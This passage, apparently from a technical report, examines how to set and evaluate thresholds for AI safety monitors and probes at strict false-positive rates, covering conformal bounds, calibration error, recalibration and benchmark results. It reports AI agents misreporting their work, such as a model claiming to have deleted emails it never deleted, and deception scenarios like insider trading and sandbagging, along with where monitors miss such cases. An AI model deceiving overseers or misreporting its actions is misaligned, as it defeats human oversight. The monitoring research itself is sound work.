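These numbers are close to 3/α because the calculation is the same as for the rule of three. If the highest score can't guarantee the budget, no lower score can, so an operator with 200 harmless examples can't certify any observed score as a threshold for a 1% budget. (Tong and colleagues also give 45 examples for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% budget at 90%, but their formula gives those two numbers the other way round.)

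Using the minimum sample substantially reduces detection, because the threshold has to be much stricter on average than the budget requires. The table shows this for a 1% budget and the bell-curve monitor with s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.95, which has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of exactly 1%.

| Harmless examples | Threshold at | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 35% |
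| 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.50% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 21st-highest | 0.70% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 47% |

More harmless data therefore improves detection even if the probe stays the same, though with diminishing returns.

The approach belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which aims to miss as few harmful cases as possible while keeping the FPR under a set limit. Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. It trains the classifier on the harmful examples and half of the harmless ones, then sets the threshold on the other half. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the amount of training data affects how many harmful cases the classifier misses but not the guarantee on false positives, so a probe can have a certified threshold and still miss most harmful cases.

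### Conformal thresholds hold on average

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that also set thresholds from ranked scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to online comments. The method scores n comments known to be harmless, ranks the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed false-positive rate. With 1,000 comments and an α of 1%, that is the tenth-highest score. In a test on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages with an α of 10%, which is far too lenient for most chatbots, the system caught 70% of toxic comments.

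The guarantee holds because a new harmless comment is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the tenth-highest is 10/1,001, just under 1%. But this probability is an average over new comments and over all the samples of 1,000 that an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one sample and may use its threshold on millions of conversations. When the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR is over 1% in about 46% of samples.

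*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that buys one expensive set of clean data. The usual guarantee holds on average across companies with different data sets, so it may not hold for this company if its sample is unlucky. The paper develops a version that holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples.

Both approaches use the same Beta distribution for the true FPR. The basic conformal guarantee keeps the distribution's mean within the budget, while Tong and colleagues keep its 95% quantile within the budget. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states the result for the mean in terms of coverage, which here is one minus the FPR. For a 1% budget, the average guarantee requires only 99 examples, while the quantile guarantee requires 299. But with 99 examples, the true FPR will be over budget in 37% of samples.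 The quantile guarantee is stronger and seems more appropriate for a monitor that blocks users directly, while the average guarantee may be enough for the first stage of a cascade.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. In its example, which uses a target error rate of 10%, the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. This advice doesn't carry over to strict error rates. With a 1% target, the same sample size gives a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.7%, which is wider relative to the target because only about ten examples, rather than a hundred, are above the threshold.

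The uncertainty in the threshold also affects later checks. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of an error rate measured on a finite test set, accounting for chance in both the threshold-setting sample and the test set. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 conversations to set a conformal threshold for a 1% false-positive budget, then finds 17 false alarms in 1,000 new conversations. If the true FPR were exactly 1%, the probability of 17 or more would be about 3%, which looks like evidence that the traffic has changed. Allowing for the uncertainty in the threshold raises that probability to about 8%.

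### From turns to conversations

All these calculations apply to whatever the operator counts as one example. If the monitor checks every turn of a conversation, a 1% FPR per turn means that far more than 1% of harmless conversations trigger an alarm. With n independent chances at rate p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If false positives are independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn gives an 18% chance of at least one false positive in a 20-turn conversation. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit would take at least 5,990 benign turns with no false positives, compared with 299 for a limit of 1% per turn.

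Turns in the same conversation are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger the monitor at every turn, while most other users never do. Without any assumption about dependence, the rate per conversation is at least p and at most n·p (capped at 1), so here it is between 1% and 20%. It is 1% if the conversations that cause any alarms cause one at every turn, and 20% if no conversation causes more than one. Gao points out that the operator can't work out the FPR per conversation from the FPR per turn alone, however many turns they test.

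The solution is to set the threshold on whole conversations. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless conversation, ranks these maxima and applies the Beta bound to them. This requires no assumption about dependence between turns, but m is now the number of conversations, so 299 turns from 15 conversations count as 15 examples. The sampled conversations also need realistic lengths. If they have 5 turns and real ones have 50, the real ones have more chances to produce a high score, and the threshold will be too low. For AI agents that may retry a failed task, the operator has to decide whether one attempt or the whole series of attempts counts as an example.

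### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

Harmful conversations that carry a harmless label tend to get high scores, so they take up the top ranks and push the threshold up. This keeps the FPR low but reduces detection. If a share ε of the threshold-setting data is really harmful and scores like other harmful cases, those cases alone produce alarms on a share ε·TPR of the data. That share can't exceed the budget, so

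TPR ≤ α / ε.

A label error rate that would hardly matter in training can make a strict threshold miss most harmful cases. If the false-positive budget is 0.1% and 1% of the examples labelled benign are actually harmful, the threshold can catch at most 10% of harmful cases, however good the probe is. For the bell-curve monitor with an AUROC of 0.99, the TPR drops from 58% to about 10%. If only 0.1% of the examples are mislabelled, its TPR is still about 50%.

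Bates and colleagues assume that the reference data are clean, but someone has to check. Checking the highest-scoring examples by hand takes little work because there are few of them. But if reviewers remove harmless messages that look suspicious, the remaining examples no longer represent harmless traffic, and the threshold will be too low. Reviewers reduce this risk when they use written criteria for what counts as harmful and don't look at the scores.

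Near-duplicate prompts make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher generates 3,000 harmless prompts by filling in 60 templates with 50 different names and places each. If the prompts were independent, they would be enough for a 0.1% false-positive budget. But if all variants of a template get nearly the same score, the sample contains only about 60 independent examples, which is barely enough for a 5% budget. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* notes that questions in language-model evaluations are often correlated like this. Grouping similar prompts and keeping one at random from each group gives a more accurate count, though it changes the mix of prompts if some groups are much larger than others.

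Duplicates can also occur across data sets. A probe has learned to give low scores to harmless examples from its training data. If copies of those examples are in the threshold-setting data, the threshold will probably be too low for new traffic. Such overlap is easy to miss. In a published benchmark for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct test requests were also in the training set.

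### Fitting a curve beyond the data

A researcher with 299 harmless examples and an FPR limit of 0.1% might fit a normal distribution to the scores and set the threshold where its top 0.1% begins. This method always produces a threshold, but the researcher can't confirm it from the data. Suppose one harmless message in 200 mentions an emergency in passing and gets a very high score. A sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing no such message. In that case, the fitted curve would put the threshold just above the scores of ordinary messages, and the true FPR would be at least 0.5%, five times the limit. Even if the sample contained one or two such messages, a curve that fits the other scores well might not account for them.

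Curves can still help with planning, for example to estimate how much data a promising monitor would need. Gao mentions work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that models monitors' ROC curves at low FPRs as straight lines on logit axes (a scale that stretches out rates near 0 and 1). But Gao uses only observed scores as thresholds and sets none when the sample is too small. This is safer for certifying a budget, because a small sample doesn't reveal the shape of the extreme tail.

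### What the guarantee assumes

The Beta bound makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it requires the harmless examples to be independent draws from the harmless traffic the monitor will run on. The basic conformal guarantee requires only that the order of the examples carries no information. Gao notes that this weaker condition isn't enough for the high-confidence Beta bound.

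The operator must also fix the probe before looking at the threshold-setting data. If the operator sets thresholds for twenty probes on the same data and deploys the one that catches the most attacks, that probe may have won partly because its threshold is too low. Dividing δ by twenty corrects for this and raises the minimum for a 1% budget from 299 examples to 597. Bates and colleagues give a bound that holds for every threshold of a single monitor at once, so the operator can compare thresholds before choosing one.

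Even when all these conditions hold, the budget applies only to harmless traffic as a whole. If nurses account for 1% of harmless conversations, a monitor could flag all of them and no others and still have an FPR of 1%. A separate threshold for each group prevents this if the system can tell which group a conversation belongs to, but each group then needs its own 299 examples.

The assumption that future traffic resembles the sample is the hardest to satisfy. A later section describes what happened when researchers moved jailbreak detectors to real user traffic. If the operator knows how the mix of traffic has changed, conformal methods can give more weight to the examples that have become more common. But a few heavily weighted examples may then determine the threshold, which makes it less stable. These methods also can't give weight to a kind of harmless conversation that is missing from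 the sample.

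## What expected calibration error measures and what it misses

Setting a threshold uses only the order of the scores, so an operator can stay within a false-positive limit even if the monitor's scores are useless as probabilities. An operator who wants to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm has to check that the scores are calibrated, and the usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE).

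To compute it, an evaluator sorts cases into bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin, the evaluator compares the mean score with the share of cases that really were harmful. ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |y_b − p_b|, summed over all bins b,

where N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, y_b the share of them that are harmful and p_b their mean score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, with a mean score of 0.75, and 120 of them are harmful. The gap is 0.15, and the bin adds 0.03 to the ECE.

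A *reliability diagram* plots the same numbers, with one point per bin, the mean score on the horizontal axis and the harmful share on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin were too high. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses larger markers for fuller bins, which helps readers see whether a point far from the diagonal represents three cases or three thousand.

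### A low ECE with misleading alarms

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. It gives 100 conversations a score of 0.9 and all the others 0.0005.

| Score | Conversations | Harmful | Harmful share | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.0085 |
| 0.0005 | 9,900 | 5 | 0.0505% | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |

The ECE is low, at 0.0085, but a reviewer who takes the 0.9 score at face value will expect 90 of the 100 alarms to be correct, and only 5 are. This gap hardly affects the ECE because the alarms make up only 1% of the traffic. A bin that holds a share w of all cases can add at most w to the ECE, so if a monitor flags 0.1% of traffic, the scores for those alarms can add at most 0.001, however wrong they are.

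A monitor that gave all 10,000 conversations the base rate, 0.001, would have an ECE of exactly zero and detect nothing.

Operators therefore need to check calibration among the high scores separately. The simplest check compares the alarms' mean score, here 0.9, with their precision, here 0.05. It requires labels for only 100 conversations. If 5 of them are harmful, the exact 95% interval for precision is about 1.6% to 11%, which is wide but far below 0.9. Low probabilities take far more labels to check, because even 1,000 conversations with a score of 0.0005 would contain on average only 0.5 harmful cases if the score is right and 2 if the true rate is four times as high.

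### Bins and small samples

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the cases in the lowest bin score 0.02 and are harmful 8% of the time, while the other half score 0.08 and are harmful 2% of the time. The mean score and the harmful share are both 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the monitor ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but can't lower it, so values computed with different bins aren't comparable.

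Equal-width bins work poorly for rare harms. With ten of them, every probability from 0 to 10% goes into the same bin, though an operator may treat a conversation with a 5% chance of harm very differently from one with a 0.01% chance. Bins with equal numbers of cases can make a large error among the highest scores look small. In the example above, the top tenth would combine the 100 alarms with 900 conversations that score 0.0005. The ECE would still be 0.0085, but the reliability diagram would show a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.85.

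Small samples make the ECE too high on average. Even if a monitor's probabilities are exactly right, the harmful share in a bin will differ from the mean score by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as an error. For n cases with a probability p of being harmful, the expected gap is about

0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 135 cases are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor will have an ECE of about 0.09 on average. With 13,500 cases, that falls to about 0.009. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each and increases this upward bias. An evaluator can estimate the bias for a test set by keeping the monitor's scores, drawing a random label for each case using its score as the probability, and averaging the ECE over many such draws.

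### Brier score and log loss

Two other common measures need no bins. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the monitor assigned to the actual outcome. Both measures have their lowest expected value when the monitor's scores equal the true probabilities.

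Unlike the ECE, both also depend on how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases. If a group of cases has score p and harmful share y, its average squared error is

(p − y)² + y(1 − y).

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero if p equals y. The second term remains even then, and is small only if the group is almost entirely harmful or almost entirely harmless. A lower Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better separation or both.

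The table compares the monitor from the example with the constant score and with a corrected version that outputs 0.05 for the alarms.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Harmful cases caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 0.00820 | 0.0262 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.001 for everything | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.0079 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05 and 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.00097 | 0.0063 | 5 of 10 |

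The constant score beats the original monitor on all three measures, even though the monitor catches half of the harmful conversations at an FPR of 0.95%. The corrected monitor beats the constant on Brier score, but only by about 2%. Its log loss is about 21% lower than the constant's, because log loss penalises very low probabilities for harmful cases more heavily. A single harmful case with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite. An operator who chose monitors by Brier score alone could easily overlook the difference between catching half of the harmful cases and catching none.

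### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration leaves the probe alone and passes its scores through a function fitted on separate labelled data.

*Temperature scaling* divides the sum z, from which the sigmoid computes the score, by a positive number T:

new score = σ(z / T).

The developer picks the T with the lowest log loss. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, so with T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made the method popular. It found that modern networks tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling removes much of the problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., 2024) found overconfidence in guard models too, which are language models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

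Temperature scaling can't fix the monitor in the example. It divides z by a positive number, which doesn't change z's sign, so a score of 0.9 stays above 0.5 and can't be lowered to 0.05.

*Platt scaling* adds a shift:

new score = σ(a·z + b).

With a = 0.47 and b = −3.99, it maps 0.9 to about 0.05 and leaves 0.0005 almost unchanged, as required in the example.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled data. It sorts the cases by score and starts with their labels, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this with larger groups until the values no longer decrease. For example, the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.

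That flexibility requires a lot of data. In the five-case example, the top value is a probability of 1 based on a single case. Someone with ten harmful conversations to fit on is probably better off with Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

### Why recalibration can't raise detection at a fixed FPR

Let g be a strictly increasing function, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive a. For any score s and threshold t,

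s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t).

The recalibrated monitor with threshold g(t) therefore flags exactly the same cases as the original monitor with threshold t, and has the same TPR and FPR. This means every point on the original ROC curve is also on the new one. The new curve has no extra points, because at any threshold the monitor flags all cases at or above some rank, and g doesn't change the ranking. If the operator resets the threshold to meet the same false-positive budget, the monitor catches the same harmful cases as before.

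Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can turn different scores into ties. An operator can't place a threshold inside a tie, so ties remove some operating points and add none. TPR at a fixed false-positive budget can therefore fall but can't rise, unless the operator breaks ties at random. AUROC can still rise, because it counts a tied positive-negative pair as half correct. In the five-case example, it rises from 4/6 to 5/6.

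This result bears on a suggestion in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) that poor calibration can make a detector score many attacks below a strict threshold even when it ranks attacks well on average. Akinrele and Gowda tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model processes. Their detectors work on text, not activations, but the argument applies equally to probes.

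That can't explain their own results, because they read the TPR at 1% FPR off each test set's ROC curve, and no strictly increasing recalibration could have changed that TPR. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Test set | Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.986 | 74% |
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.982 | 55% |
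| Same sources as the training data | Hybrid that switches between detectors | 0.913 | 0% |
| Harmless prompts worded like attacks | Classifier on word frequencies | 0.923 | 23% |

Detection is limited here because some harmless prompts score higher than many of the attacks. The reason is clearest in the last row, where the harmless prompts deliberately contain words typical of attacks. On the same prompts, LLM Guard, an existing tool that Akinrele and Gowda tested for comparison, caught no attacks at 1% FPR and 0.3% at 5%. Relabelling the scores can't fix this ranking, though better training data or a second source of information might help. The first three rows are also imprecise because that test set has only 40 harmless prompts. A 1% FPR limit therefore allows no false alarms, and the result depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompt.

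Akinrele and Gowda also argue that probabilities must match observed rates for a chosen threshold to give the intended operating point, which is partly true. If scores are calibrated on current traffic, an operator can estimate the FPR without labels by adding up 1 − p over the alarms and dividing by the same sum over all traffic. For the misleading monitor in the example, this estimate would be 0.1%, when the true FPR is 0.95%. But an operator who sets the threshold on known harmless conversations does not have to rely on the probabilities.

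The proof assumes that one increasing function is applied to the final score. Using a separate function for each topic or language can reorder cases from different groups and so change the ROC curve. Mishra and colleagues show how much differences between groups can affect AUROC. When they tested a probe on 15 new groups of physics problems, its AUROC was 0.82 overall but only 0.67 and 0.69 within the two types of problem. The overall figure was higher because the probe gave higher scores to the type with more positives. Recalibrating token scores before averaging them can also change the order of whole conversations.

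### What recalibration does improve

Under the cost rule from earlier, an alarm is worth raising if the probability of harm is above a cut-off. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. The example monitor's score of 0.9 is far above that, but the true probability of harm is 5%, which is below it. Raising all 100 alarms produces 95 false alarms, while ignoring them misses 5 harmful cases, which is as bad as 50 false alarms.

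Calibration also matters when an operator combines two monitors. Suppose the operator averages their scores, and Monitor A is overconfident in the way described above. One conversation gets 0.9 from A and 0.01 from B, and another gets 0.01 from A and 0.4 from B. The averages are about 0.46 and 0.21. If recalibration lowers A's 0.9 to 0.05, the first average drops to 0.03 and the order reverses. Recalibrating one monitor can therefore change the ROC curve of the combined score, for better or worse, because it isn't equivalent to applying an increasing function to that score.

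In a cascade, calibration can determine which cases are examined further. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a *polynomial probe*, which starts as a linear probe and then adds products of two activations, then three, up to five. After each step, the probe computes a probability and continues only if it is between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, a score of 0.9 ends the process. If temperature scaling lowers that score to 0.75, the probe computes another term and may reach a different verdict. An overconfident first stage therefore saves computation by stopping early on uncertain cases, which most need the later terms.

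Recalibration is also useful when people read the scores as probabilities. A policy of warning users at 5% and suspending them at 90% depends on accurate probabilities, while a reviewer who works through a queue from the top needs only the ranking.

### Correcting for the base rate

Probes often learn from data in which harmful examples are common. A probe that was well calibrated on such data will give probabilities that are far too high on real traffic. If only the base rate differs, Bayes' rule gives the correction. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p),

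new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A score of 0.9 from a probe trained on half harmful and half harmless examples corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, with base-rate odds of 1 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is harmful instead, the base-rate odds become 1 to 9,999, so the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

| Score on balanced data | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
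|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

If a probe is calibrated on balanced data and one in 10,000 real prompts is harmful, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only if the probe's score is above 0.9999. Few test sets could show whether scores are accurate to four decimal places. Training sets can also contain mostly harmful examples. In the one Akinrele and Gowda used, 504 of 694 prompts were attacks. A calibrated score of 0.9 from such data would mean about a 0.03% chance of harm at the same rate of one in 10,000.

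The correction adds the same constant to every z, so it is Platt scaling with a = 1 and leaves the ROC curve unchanged. It requires an estimate of the true base rate, and an estimate that is ten times too high makes these small probabilities about ten times too high.

It is often wrong to assume that only the base rate differs. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on other data with the threshold left at 0.5. If the scores had been calibrated for that data, more than half of the alarms would have been correct. But on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, 33% of the linear probe's alarms and 44% of the polynomial probe's were correct.

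The paper attributes this mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful. For instance, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels as harmless. The base rate seems to matter at least as much. The linear probe had a TPR of 79% and an FPR of 12.5%, which would have given a precision of 86% on a test set that was half harmful. But a lower base rate can't explain why the FPR was 33% at the same threshold on a third dataset, from OpenAI. The harmless texts there must have differed in content or labelling.

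### Measured calibration of monitors on model internals

Few studies report the ECE of probes. Oldfield and colleagues plotted it for the polynomial probe and a small neural network of similar size, on data like that used to train them, and judged both "reasonably well-calibrated". The ToxicChat results suggest that this calibration doesn't hold on new data.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, tried to predict early in a reply whether it would turn out unsafe. They let a model write the first ten tokens, sampled 16 continuations from that point, and had a judge model label each one. The share of unsafe continuations served as the target, so their ECE compares predictions with estimated risks instead of yes-or-no outcomes. The main version of their monitor is a separate language model that receives the probabilities the monitored model assigned to possible next tokens. They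 also trained a variant on the monitored model's internal activations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 1,000 prompts:

| Input to the monitor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.0249 | 0.0141 |
| Internal activations | 0.0290 | 0.0886 |

The ECEs are nearly equal, but the Brier score of the activation-based variant is six times as high. The square root of the Brier score gives the variant a typical error of about 0.30 on a single prompt, compared with 0.12 for the main version. The variant's predictions are often far off for individual prompts, but ECE doesn't detect this because they are about right on average within each bin.

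The same judge labeled the training and evaluation data for both versions. In a separate test, the judge mislabeled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe. A monitor that reproduced those mistakes would still get a low ECE, so an ECE of 0.025 shows agreement with the judge more than accuracy about harm.

Huang and colleagues also report ECEs between 0.45 and 0.69 for ordinary linear probes, but these figures are weak evidence that linear probes are badly calibrated. Linear safety probes usually learn to recognise harmful prompts. If the probes in this study did too, a high score correctly marked a dangerous request as harmful, but it counted as an error whenever the model would have refused.

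The most detailed comparison comes from Mishra and colleagues, although they study reliability rather than harm. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as positive if changing the detail makes the model, Qwen2.5-7B, markedly less confident in the correct answer. On 135 families, 70 of them positive, they compared their probe with other predictors, including eight that don't use activations. They report the ECE for four predictors, each tested only on families it wasn't trained on.

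| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine measurements without activations | 0.705 | 0.106 | 0.229 | 14% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.214 | 36% |
| Probe on activations | 0.760 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 29% |
| Nine measurements plus activations | 0.772 | 0.171 | 0.224 | 29% |

The combined predictor has the highest AUROC but also the highest ECE. The predictor based on next-token uncertainty has the highest TPR at 10% FPR, although it ranks third of these four by AUROC. An operator could choose a different predictor from this table depending on whether they ranked them by AUROC, Brier score or TPR at 10% FPR.

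The sample is too small to show which choice is right. The difference between 36% and 29% detection is five families. With 135 cases in ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.09 ± 0.02, so three of the four values are consistent with perfect calibration. Only the combined predictor's 0.171 is clearly too high to be due to chance. Platt scaling might well reduce it, but would not change the AUROC of 0.772 or the 29% TPR at 10% FPR.

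## Benchmark results for deception and high-stakes probes at fixed false-positive rates

Most published results for probes at strict thresholds come from benchmarks, in which researchers score a fixed set of labelled cases and report the true-positive rate (TPR) at a stated false-positive rate (FPR), often 1%. At 1% FPR, probes for deception or high-stakes conversations have TPRs ranging from 18% to 96%. These figures are hard to compare because the papers count false positives on different kinds of harmless cases and sometimes in different units.

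### A deception probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on pairs of prompts, one honest and one deceptive, and tested the probes in situations that give a model a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, it has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. McKenzie and colleagues, who reused some of the project's data, mention other tests in which the model can hide a possible rule violation from an auditor or deliberately do badly on exam questions.

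The paper reported a TPR of at least 96% at 1% FPR, with false positives counted on ordinary chat responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the TPR fell to 73.2%. That is still high for such a strict threshold, but it means the probe misses about 27% of deceptive responses rather than at most 4%. AUROC can't reveal a mistake like this because it doesn't involve a threshold.

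### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* tests whether AI agents report honestly on what they did. It has 477 tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping, and each task puts the agent under some pressure, such as a conflicting order from someone in authority or a limit on queries. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. A language model judge compares each report with the record of what happened and checks for false claims (falsification), omissions of known problems (concealment) and evasive wording (equivocation).

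The benchmark also includes a small test of three probes, one for each kind of deception. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processes transcripts produced by Gemini models. A probe's score for a trajectory (one complete run of a task) is its highest score on any token in the agent's text. A combined detector raises an alarm if any probe does.

| Detector | Deceptive / other trajectories | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
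|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three combined | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe catches 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories (19%) at 1% FPR, 21 (57%) at 2% and all of them at 5%. The bell-curve monitor with s = 1 and the same AUROC would catch 71% at 1%. The probe seems closer to the monitor with s = 0.5, whose harmful scores cluster just below the strict threshold. The sample is small, and the exact 95% confidence intervals for the TPR are 8% to 35% at 1% FPR and 39% to 73% at 2%.

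The combined detector has only two more deceptive trajectories to detect than the falsification probe, but at 2% FPR it catches 14 and the falsification probe catches 21. This is probably because its three probes must together stay within the 2% FPR, so each needs a stricter threshold.

The FPRs in the table are also less strict than they look. *AgentDecept* counts false positives per neutral turn but detections per trajectory, and a trajectory has 16 turns on average. An FPR of 2% per turn could mean alarms on anywhere from 2% to 32% of harmless 16-turn trajectories, or about 28% if the turns are independent. A trajectory's score is its highest token score, so an alarm on an innocent turn of a deceptive trajectory counts as a detection. A probe that raised an alarm on a random 2% of turns would therefore be counted as detecting about 28% of deceptive trajectories.

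The AUROC limits how bad this can be, because it compares whole trajectories. Let a be the share of non-deceptive trajectories that raise an alarm and T the TPR at the same threshold. The earlier inequality, AUROC ≤ a·T + (1 − a), then gives

a ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − T).

At the 2% threshold, the falsification probe detects 57% of deceptive trajectories and flags at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 4.9%, of the others. At the 1% threshold, that limit is about 2.6%. Both limits assume that the AUROC and the TPR use the same trajectory scores. If they do, the false alarms must be concentrated in a few trajectories, unless the neutral turns came from somewhere else. At the 5% threshold, the TPR is 100%, so the inequality gives no limit.

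These probes also can't show whether the Gemini models "knew" they were deceiving anyone, because the activations come from a different model that only read the transcript. The results are better evidence about detecting false reports from text than about detecting an agent's intentions.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, such as a teacher whose class finds dead fish near a chemical plant and a teacher whose pupils have lost interest in composting, and then wrote messages that people in those situations might send. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those with the most obvious giveaway words, but a classifier that only counted words still classified 88.9% of the training messages correctly. "Emergency" was one of the words that best predicted high stakes,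 which may be why the probe flagged a food delivery as high-stakes.

On new messages from the same process, the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. On six test sets from other sources, the main probe's AUROC averaged 0.916. At 1% FPR on those sets, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false positives directly affect users.

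The test sets differ greatly in how well they can measure a 1% FPR. Half the cases in each are low-stakes, which gives these approximate numbers:

| Test set | Low-stakes cases | False alarms allowed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) | 1,492 | 14 |
| Aya Redteaming (attempts to elicit harm) | 756 | 7 |
| ToolACE (tool use) | 367 | 3 |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 302 | 3 |
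| Mental Health (social media posts) | 270 | 2 |
| MTS Dialog (doctor–patient conversations) | 43 | 0 |

On MTS Dialog, the highest-scoring low-stakes conversation alone determines the TPR, so it has a lot of influence on the average over the six sets.

On the social media posts, the probes raised false alarms on very short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on longer posts about depressive episodes in which individual sentences dealt with ways of coping or minor details. On ToolACE, they missed many cases in which the stakes depended on where the model was being used. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most people, but GPT-4o rated it as high-stakes when an agent did it for a company that trades on the answer. Training on more messages like those that caused false alarms could reduce them, but catching the missed cases requires information that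 the conversation may not contain.

### Tool-call errors and FPR at 90% TPR

Some papers fix the TPR and report the FPR instead. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect when a language model calls a software tool incorrectly, for example with a plausible but wrong argument. When set to catch 90% of incorrect calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls for models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% for models with about 8 billion.

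This convention suits an operator who has decided how many missed errors to tolerate and wants to know how many false alarms will result. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, made errors in about 10.5% of calls. At 90% TPR and the average FPR of 34%, 1,000 calls would produce about 95 correct alarms and 304 false ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model check its call again.

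The FPR at 90% TPR barely constrains the TPR at a strict threshold. If the ROC curve passes through an FPR of 34% and a TPR of 90%, the TPR at 1% FPR can be anything from 0 to 90%. The estimate is also imprecise because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring errors. Yeats and colleagues kept 30% of their 750 calls per model for testing, so the test set for Llama-3.3-70B contains only about 24 errors, and the probe can miss at most two of them to reach 90% TPR.

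Yeats and colleagues also compared two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base:

| Model | AUROC | FPR at 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|
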